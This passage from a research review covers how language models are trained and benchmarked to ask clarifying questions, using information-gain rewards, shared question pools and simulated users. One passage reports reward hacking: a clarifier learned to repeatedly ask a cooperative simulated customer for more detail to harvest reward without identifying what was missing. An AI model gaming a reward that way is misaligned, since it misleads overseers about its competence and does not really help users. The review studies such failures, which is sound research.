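A third reward scores the final answer by its overlap with the correct one.

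Li, Wu and Meng also trained versions of the model without one or both of the rewards for asking. Without the second reward, the model asked for clarification on only 17.1% of ambiguous questions, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.736. Without the information-gain reward, it asked for clarification on 76.3% of them, but its answer score fell to 0.744. With neither reward, the score was 0.683. The two rewards improved the answers about equally, though each figure comes from a single training run.

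The paper credits the information-gain reward with making the questions themselves more useful, because the average answer score after a question fell from 0.768 to 0.700 without it. But the two versions asked about different sets of cases, so part of the gap may come from which cases they chose.

CIGAsk still asks too often. It asks for clarification on 26% of clear questions, which are far more common than ambiguous ones in PACIFIC. If 16% of the test questions are ambiguous, about 61% of the model's requests for clarification are unnecessary. Gemma-2-9B, trained with the same method, asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones, so by the same calculation about one in six of its requests was unnecessary.

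On Gemma, CIGAsk's answer score was 0.774, compared with 0.726 for SGP, an earlier training method. On Zephyr-7B, it scored 0.709, compared with 0.681 for ACT, another earlier method. The SGP and ACT scores come from their own papers, which used different test procedures, so these comparisons are less certain than those between versions of CIGAsk.

The method also worked on other data, but mostly with newly trained models rather than ones that had already learned to ask. Li, Wu and Meng trained a separate model on AbgCoQA, a set of conversations about written passages. It scored 0.724, compared with 0.554 for the best prompt. On AmbigNQ, a set of general questions, 79% of them ambiguous, another trained model gave exactly the right answer 51.1% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the best prompts.

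Some evidence suggests that the ability itself carries over. Without further training, the PACIFIC model asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two general knowledge sets, and it answered slightly better than the original model when it had to answer directly. When someone asked who had won the Oscar for best director "this month", it asked which year they meant.

### A clarifier for customer service agents

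Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied a similar reward to τ-Bench, where agents help simulated customers of a shop or an airline by operating software. They added a second, smaller model called a clarifier. After each action the agent takes with its software, the clarifier reads the conversation and either does nothing or asks the customer one question. The agent itself receives no extra training.

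The reward is the change in the average log-probability of each token in a written statement of the customer's goal. In one example, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of sneakers using a gift card. When the clarifier asked her to confirm the exchange, the average fell from −3.26 to −3.32, a reward of −0.05. When it asked how she wanted to pay, her reply included the gift card number, and the average rose to −2.62, a reward of 0.65, which makes each token of the goal about 1.9 times as likely on average.

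The clarifier gets zero reward if it asks nothing and a negative reward if it asks a useless question. The method can therefore teach a model when to ask, without using ambiguity labels.

The trained clarifier was a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five agents completed with no clarifier, with the larger Qwen3-8B as an untrained clarifier, and with the trained clarifier. Each figure gives equal weight to the shop and the airline.

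| Agent | No clarifier | Untrained clarifier | Trained clarifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4% | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 39.6% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| Average | 23.6% | 23.0% | 27.0% |

The trained clarifier produced an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over no clarifier and made conversations only 0.3 steps longer. (The paper reports 3.7 points, but its figures for the five agents give 3.4.) With DeepSeek-V3.2, the untrained clarifier helped just as much but asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained one.

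Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier only on shop tasks, yet it helped more on airline tasks, where average success rose by 5.4 points, compared with 1.4 on shop tasks. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but the airline test has just 50 tasks, so a gain of 5.4 points means each agent completed fewer than three additional tasks on average. If all 165 tasks counted equally, the overall gain would be about 2.6 points.

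Better questions may help weak agents only a little. When the customer stated the whole goal in the first message, the Qwen3-8B agent still completed only 18.0% of tasks, almost the same as with the trained clarifier. Most of its failures must have had causes other than not knowing the goal, as with Llama-4-Scout's poor aim in Battleship.

Deng and colleagues also trained clarifiers with other rewards, using Qwen3-8B as the agent. A clarifier rewarded for questions that a language model rated highly did as well as their own on the shop tasks, but it lowered the agent's success rate on the airline tasks from 14.3% to 8.0%. Evidently, a question can be rated highly without helping the agent.

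Another clarifier was rewarded for the probability of the goal after the reply, without subtracting the probability before it. The agent's average success was 12.8%, compared with 17.8% with the full reward, which the paper takes as evidence that the subtraction matters. This is hard to reconcile with the training method, which only compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation. Those questions all share the same probability before the reply, so subtracting it can't change their ranking. Unless the two versions treated the option of not asking differently, the 5-point gap may come from chance differences between training runs. If so, the main gain of 3.4 points is also less certain.

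### Disagreement among several models

Both methods need data with a known answer or goal. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) avoids this by having five different language models answer the same request. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If all five answers agree, the entropy is zero and the request is probably clear. If they disagree, the request may be missing something.

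Suppose two of five models recommend one kind of gift, two recommend another and the fifth recommends a third. The entropy of their answers is 1.52 bits. A language model then writes a clarifying question and a simulated reply, and the five models answer again. If four of them now agree, the entropy falls to 0.72 bits, so the question's gain is 0.80 bits. CLAIM tries three questions for each unclear request and keeps the one with the highest gain.

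One model disagreeing with the others is enough to mark a request as unclear, so a separate language model also judges whether information is missing. A third judgement settles any conflict between these two signals. They conflicted for 52% of the training requests, so disagreement among models is far from a complete measure of ambiguity.

CLAIM uses information gain to choose training examples, not as the reward. Yang, Zhao and Dou first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate about 10,000 of these examples. They then used reinforcement learning to reward sensible, correctly formatted replies that made the same decision as the examples. Preparing the data takes the five models up to 25 calls per request, but the finished model runs without them.

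They tested it on three sets of requests they hadn't used for training. The table shows how often each model correctly decided whether to ask. ClariLM is an earlier method that used about 120,000 training examples.

| Test | Requests that need a question | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | ClariLM | CLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM's test set | 61.9% | 61.4% | 81.3% | 81.9% |
| IN3 | 88.0% | 78.7% | 89.7% | 87.0% |
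| CLAMBER | 50.0% | 54.9% | 64.2% | 65.2% |

CLAIM roughly matches ClariLM using a twelfth of the data. But on IN3, a model that asked about every request would be right 88% of the time, slightly more often than CLAIM. CLAMBER is a better test because only half its requests need a question. CLAIM is right about two-thirds of the time on it. Seven models without this training, including DeepSeek-R1, scored between 53% and 62%, so strong reasoning alone wasn't enough to judge reliably when to ask.

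The clearest evidence for information gain comes from comparing versions trained to imitate examples chosen with and without it. A language model judged whether their questions concerned the same missing detail as the reference question. On ClariLM's test set, they did 43% of the time without information gain and 55% with it, before any reinforcement learning. The improvement was larger on the other two sets, at 21 points on IN3 and 17 on CLAMBER. Reinforcement learning then improved decisions about when to ask on all three sets, but on IN3 it lowered the share of questions that concerned the same detail as the reference from 72% to 63%.

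In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred CLAIM's replies to those of most other models, though its advantage was smaller against larger models. None of these tests measured whether the user's answer led to a better result. τ-Bench provides more direct evidence on that, though the gains there are small.

### How a reward for information can go wrong

A gain in probability depends on the model used to calculate it. If the reference model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, perhaps because it assumes that users usually mean the latest year, even a reply that removes all doubt can score at most 0.15 bits. Yet another user with the same question might have meant the year before. Similarly, if five models share a wrong assumption, CLAIM would find no disagreement and might classify an incomplete request as clear.

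The scoring model can also change during training. CIGAsk keeps its reference model frozen. When Li, Wu and Meng instead had the model being trained score its own questions, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the model asked for clarification on only 23.3% of ambiguous questions. Deng and colleagues also had the clarifier's own model do the scoring, but its reward rose steadily with no sign of collapse. The two studies differ in their tasks and training methods, so it isn't clear when freezing the reference model is necessary.

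The simulated user can cause a more obvious failure. In early experiments, Deng and colleagues used τ-Bench's standard customer, which is designed to cooperate and reveal the goal gradually. The clarifier learned to keep asking whether the customer had anything else to add, because the customer revealed another part of the goal each time. This earned a high reward even though the clarifier hadn't worked out what was missing. Deng and colleagues then trained the clarifier with a stricter customer that answered such questions with "No, that's all."

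A strict customer has the opposite bias, since many real people would answer an open question helpfully. An unreliable one does more damage. When Li, Wu and Meng used a 3-billion-parameter model as the user, CIGAsk's answer score fell to 0.677. This simulated user gave a reply that fitted the intended meaning in only one of the eight ambiguous cases checked. For example, when asked which period it meant, the simulated user named the fiscal year 2019 instead of the first to second quarter. With a 7-billion-parameter user, all eight replies were right and the answer score was 0.783, close to the result with GPT-4o.

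None of the three papers trained a model on replies from real people, who may misunderstand a question, not know the answer or stop replying. CIGAsk also depends on people's labels for what counts as ambiguous. A model trained on those labels may ask too many or too few questions when users phrase things differently from the people in the data.

An information reward may also favour the wrong details. Deng and colleagues' reward covers every token in the customer's goal, so a reply containing a long card number can earn more than a single word that determines what the agent should do. The agent in the sneaker example needed the card number, but the method would also reward getting a number that was irrelevant to the task. None of the rewards measures how much an interruption burdens a particular user. CIGAsk's fixed penalty comes closest, but it applies only when the original question was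 already clear, so the model isn't penalised for asking about an ambiguity that wouldn't have changed the answer.

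## A common test of question choice

GPT-5's questions in Battleship averaged 0.47 bits, and a useful question in CIGAsk's training could earn a reward of 0.42. These numbers don't show which questions were better, because the experiments measure uncertainty about different things and use different starting beliefs.

| Experiment | Source of the uncertainty | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
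| Grand and colleagues, Battleship | A full model of the possible boards | High EIG about the board |
| Choudhury and colleagues, BED-LLM | The questioning model's own list of targets | High EIG about the target |
| Yang and colleagues, CLAIM | Disagreement among five models | More agreement after a simulated reply |
| Chi and colleagues, CLARINET | A search system's ranking, checked against the known book | A reply that lifts the right book in the ranking |
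| Li and colleagues, QuestBench | Rules or equations with one missing fact | A question that settles the target |
| Pu and colleagues, LHAW | Details deleted from an instruction | More tasks solved |

No published benchmark appears to score question choice in the same way across such different tasks and several model families, but these experiments contain most of the parts for one. The test described here combines those parts, and nobody seems to have run it. Its central score, which compares each model's question with a shared pool of candidates, is a new proposal.

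### Scoring against a shared pool

The test starts from a set of unfinished conversations, each saved at a point where something is still missing. Every tested model proposes about ten questions for each conversation, as in Battleship. All the proposals go into one pool, along with some questions written by people. Each model then asks the question it thinks best, which joins the pool if it isn't already there. The score is:

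score = EIG of the chosen question ÷ highest EIG in the shared pool

If the best question in the pool has an EIG of 0.80 bits and a model asks one worth 0.60, it scores 0.75.

A model's own candidates would be a poor standard for judging its choice of question, as results from *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* illustrate. The researchers extracted the questions that two Qwen3 models considered while trying to identify one of 40 cities, and calculated what each question would have gained. When the models could see which cities remained, the smaller one picked the best of its own candidates 36% of the time and the larger one 26%. But the larger model had better candidates, so its chosen questions gained more. The table's last two columns show the gain from each model's chosen questions, divided first by the best gain among its own candidates and then by the larger model's best gain.

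| Model | Chosen question (bits) | Best own candidate (bits) | Score, own candidates | Score, common standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.66 | 1.11 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 1.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The smaller model scores higher only when each model is measured against its own standard. This illustration is rough because the two models were at different points in different games. The gains are realised gains, so they can exceed 1 bit, the most a yes/no question can gain on average. With all 40 cities still possible, "Is it Tokyo?" gains 5.3 bits if the guess is right. A score based on realised gains would reward lucky guesses, so the common test uses EIG.

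The pool needs questions from every tested family for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best question from the GPT models for some conversation is worth 0.50 bits, while a Claude model finds one worth 0.80. A GPT model that asked the 0.50-bit question would score 1.00 if the pool contained only GPT questions, but 0.63 in the shared pool.

Even a shared pool may miss the best possible question, so a score of 1.00 means only that the pool contains no better one. A new model could also lower the older models' scores by adding a better question, so published results should use a fixed version of the pool and report the EIG in bits beside each score. The score should exclude conversations where even the best question has an EIG near zero, because the ratio would make a difference between 0.01 and 0.02 bits look large.

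In a second round, every model could pick from the same shuffled pool of questions. Comparing the two rounds would show whether a model has trouble thinking of good questions or recognising them.

### Whose beliefs define the uncertainty

If an EIG calculation uses the tested model's probabilities, the model can score well because those probabilities are wrong. In the BED-LLM game with a male target, GPT-4o mini still listed two women among its 15 candidates. If all 15 names had equal weight, asking whether the target was a woman would have an EIG of 0.57 bits under the model's probabilities, but its real value is zero because the player already knows the answer.

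The common test should use a full model of the task where one exists, as in Battleship. For open conversation, a workable substitute comes from the way Kriz and colleagues trained their model. They fixed a list of possible targets in advance, gave each the same probability, and had a separate, larger language model estimate the answers.

Kobalczyk and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that every solution that fits the request is equally likely, because the true distribution of what people want is unknown and a model's own preferences may be a biased guide to it. Researchers who have records of real requests could use the frequencies in those records instead.

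The source of the answer probabilities matters too. In *Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026), two language models, Qwen and GLM, each answered yes/no questions about 111 items, such as an otter and a calendar. Probabilities learned from one model's answers did not carry over to the other unless the planning allowed for both models. The common test could therefore calculate every score several times, each time with answer probabilities from a different model family. If Claude models rank first only when a Claude model supplies the probabilities, the ranking isn't reliable.

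A panel of models can still share a wrong assumption, so the beliefs behind the scores need a check against known goals. If these beliefs are right, realised gain should equal EIG on average over many conversations. Suppose the chosen questions have an average EIG of 0.5 bits, but the replies raise the log probability of the true goals by only 0.2 bits on average. If there are enough conversations to rule out chance, the beliefs must be wrong.

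### The user's goal or the decision

In the flight example, a question's score depends on whether the EIG is calculated for the purpose of the trip or for the right ticket. Suppose the pool contains only "Is it A or B?" and "Is it A?". For the purpose of the trip, the first question scores 1.00 and the second 0.81. For the right ticket, the first scores 0.38 and the second 1.00.

*CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to clarify, makes the same distinction between information about a goal and value for a decision. It measures value as the improvement over letting the agent continue by itself and ask any questions it would have asked anyway. This is a sensible training signal, but it also depends on how well the agent uses answers. Two models could ask the same question and get different scores, so the measure suits a test of complete agents better than a test of question choice.

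*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two aims directly on ambiguous factual questions. Its system, REVOIR, lists five possible meanings of a request and proposes five clarifying questions. It simulates the user's replies, drafts an answer after each, and estimates how good each answer would be. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the penalty for asking. A variant chooses questions by EIG instead.

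With GPT-5.4-mini, the EIG variant and a method that asked questions until its uncertainty was low enough gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Much of the information they gathered evidently made little difference to the answer. The common test should therefore calculate EIG about whatever determines the right decision, and report the value of information alongside it.

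### When the best first question looks worthless

All the scores so far are calculated only one question ahead. Suppose the traveller's assistant may ask two questions. Whether she needs a refundable ticket depends on her employer's rule if the trip is for work and on her own preference if it is private. Work and private trips are equally likely, and so are yes and no for both the rule and the preference.

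| First question | EIG about the ticket (bits) | Gain after the best second question (bits) | Chance of the right ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the trip for work?" | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| "Does your employer require a refundable ticket?" | 0.19 | 0.50 | 75% |
| "Do you prefer a refundable ticket?" | 0.19 | 0.50 | 75% |

The answer to the first question gives no information about the ticket by itself, but the assistant can use it to choose the next question. The first question would therefore get zero under a one-step score.

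Sengupta studied problems in which a context determines which facts matter. A correct prediction earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Across 16 noisy versions of one task, looking three questions ahead earned 0.037 points more per case than looking two ahead. The difference was 0.442 points in a task designed so that the answers were useful only in combination.

Looking ahead quickly takes much more computation, because the number of possible conversations multiplies with every question. Grand and colleagues cite a proof that the general planning problem is computationally intractable. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (2024) uses a limited tree of simulated questions and replies, and includes the gains that follow each question in that question's score.

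To save computation, Sengupta keeps a one-step score but measures information about the hidden cause of the answers instead of the decision. In the flight example, the cause could be the kind of trip together with the one fact that matters for it. Under this score, "Is the trip for work?" gains 1 bit and the other questions gain 0.5 each. On the noisy tasks, a planner built on such a score came within 0.003 points of a full three-question search with about a twelfth of the computation.

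This works only with a suitable description of the cause. If the cause includes the kind of trip, the rule and the preference, all three questions gain exactly 1 bit, so they all score the same. When Sengupta added irrelevant noise to the description in the noisy tasks, the planner's earnings fell to zero, although the problem hadn't changed.

*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) notes that one-step choice often performs well in practice and gives a bound on how far it can fall short of full planning. Kriz and colleagues found that in Twenty Questions, looking two questions ahead instead of one barely reduced the number of remaining animals. The common test can therefore generally use the one-step score, adding a two-step score for tasks small enough to calculate it exactly. These tasks should include some like the flight example, where the two scores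 disagree.

### What a question costs the user

A question can have a high expected information gain (EIG) because it leaves the user to find the solution. Kobalczyk and colleagues give the extreme case of listing every possible solution and asking which one is right. The answer would remove all uncertainty, but the user would have to examine the whole list.

Researchers include this cost in different ways. Kobalczyk and colleagues define a question's usefulness as its EIG minus the expected cost of the answer. *Value of Information* (2026) subtracts a fixed cost from the expected improvement in the decision, and the agent stops asking when no question's expected improvement exceeds that cost. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns questions about uncertain images, divides EIG by cost.

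Subtraction and division can favour different questions. Suppose one question gains 0.3 bits and takes 1 unit of the user's effort, while another gains 0.8 bits and takes 4. Division favours the first, at 0.3 bits per unit against 0.2. If each unit of effort is worth 0.1 bits to the user, subtraction favours the second, at 0.4 bits against 0.2. Division makes sense when the user has a fixed amount of effort for several questions. For one question, subtraction is easier to justify, though someone has to decide how much the user's effort is worth.

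REVOIR bases the penalty for a question on its length. There is no penalty up to a set number of words, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice that number. If the limit is 100 words, a 150-word question has a penalty of 0.5, where a perfect final answer is worth 1. Length is easy to count but misses some of the user's effort, since a short question like "What is your tax number?" may require the user to look up the answer.

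Asking more questions can also make them worse. In *Asking What Matters*, the share of questions that the user could answer fell as the number of questions rose. The common test could report the number of questions, their length and the share a user could answer, then calculate the net value using several different values for the user's time, since a busy executive and a hobbyist with free time may want different assistants.

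The consequences of a wrong guess also matter. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask when acting immediately risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve with full information. If a user can easily correct a bad answer, the loss is small. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall, even counting the corrections. The test therefore has to state whether corrections are possible.

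### Who answers

Researchers can compute the shared-pool score without a live user, because the conversations are fixed and they calculate EIG before anyone answers. They need only a realistic estimate of how often people answer wrongly or don't know. That estimate should come from people's answers to each type of question, because a single error rate, as in the Battleship formula, would favour vague questions.

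A test that uses full conversations needs someone to answer the model's questions, and a simulated user can change what the test measures. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the simulated user replies with the exact details the researchers removed from the task. If it gives these details whatever the agent asks, a vague question works as well as a precise one. Such an experiment can test when an agent should ask, but not what it should ask. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), one model plays the user and marks the final answer, so any misreading of the task could affect both its replies and its marking.

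Simulated users are also easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

Training a model to act as a user may help. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues trained user models on real conversations and found that assistants performed substantially worse with these simulated users. The survey also reports that simulated users in shop tasks represent some demographic groups and dialects less faithfully than others. A model could therefore ask questions that suit the simulated user but confuse some of the people that user is meant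 to represent.

Real people can also give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that a simulated customer in the usual tests can't decide against the purchase, because the researchers have fixed its goal. It describes a Google study in which researchers told simulated shoppers to quit if they became too annoyed. The shoppers still didn't behave like the people in 4,146 recorded conversations.

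Some of the evidence is positive. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers maths tutoring and document writing, simulated users with detailed profiles gave assistants ratings that had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user's decisions to accept an answer with people's and found agreement in 72 of 89 cases. This level of agreement may be enough to detect large differences between models, but not small ones.

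The common test should give every model the same simulated user, as in Battleship. That user should answer some questions incorrectly and others with "I don't know". Chi and colleagues found that a single wrong answer could seriously disrupt a system that updated its probabilities after each reply, and that the right book dropped in the ranking as the conversation went on. A smaller set of conversations with real people should then show whether the models still rank in the same order.

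### Asking, choosing and using the answer

A model can fail to ask, ask the wrong question or fail to use a good answer. Grand and colleagues distinguished these failures by separately replacing the Captain's questions, shots and decisions with calculations. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) also gives separate marks for noticing that a request is incomplete, covering everything missing and doing so in few turns. Its experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all three roles, so a blind spot in the tested model could also affect the marks.

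The common test would measure three abilities in separate rounds:

1. **The decision to ask.** The model may ask or answer. In half the conversations the best question is worth more than it costs, and in the other half it isn't. The results list how often the model asks in each half, so a model that always asks can't hide behind an average.
2. **The choice of question.** The model has to ask something, and its question receives the shared-pool score.
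3. **The use of the answer.** All models receive the same conversation with the same good question and reply, then finish the task.

Combining the three results into one number would hide the differences between them. A developer can fix a model's reluctance to ask questions with a better instruction or an extra program, but neither will help much if the model can't use the answers.

Results should list the settings used, because a setting can affect one ability without affecting others. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, and more reasoning didn't reliably improve its answers either. If models are tested at different effort levels, their ranking could partly reflect those levels.

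### Several prompts

The last choice is how to instruct the models. Suppose two models get the following invented shared-pool scores under two prompts that mean the same thing.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Y | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.725 |

X would score well ahead of Y in a test with only the first prompt, but Y has the slightly higher average. Y is also the safer choice for someone who will write her own prompt and can't test it. A company that can test many prompts and keep the best one may still prefer X.

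Rankings do change like this in practice. *State of What Art?* (2024) tested older models with many paraphrases of each instruction. The model rankings from different paraphrases agreed only slightly to moderately on ten tasks, and strongly on just two. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar problem when it gave a judge model five paraphrases of its instructions. The positions of four newer models changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts when the judge marked their factual answers, but never changed when it marked their conversation.

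Whether one prompt is enough therefore depends on the task, and researchers can find out only by trying several. The common test should use about five prompts, fixed in advance and written by people who haven't seen the results. Researchers should run each prompt several times on every model and report the score for each prompt, the average and the lowest score. To measure what a model can do with a well-chosen prompt, they could select its best prompt on one set of conversations and report its score on another.
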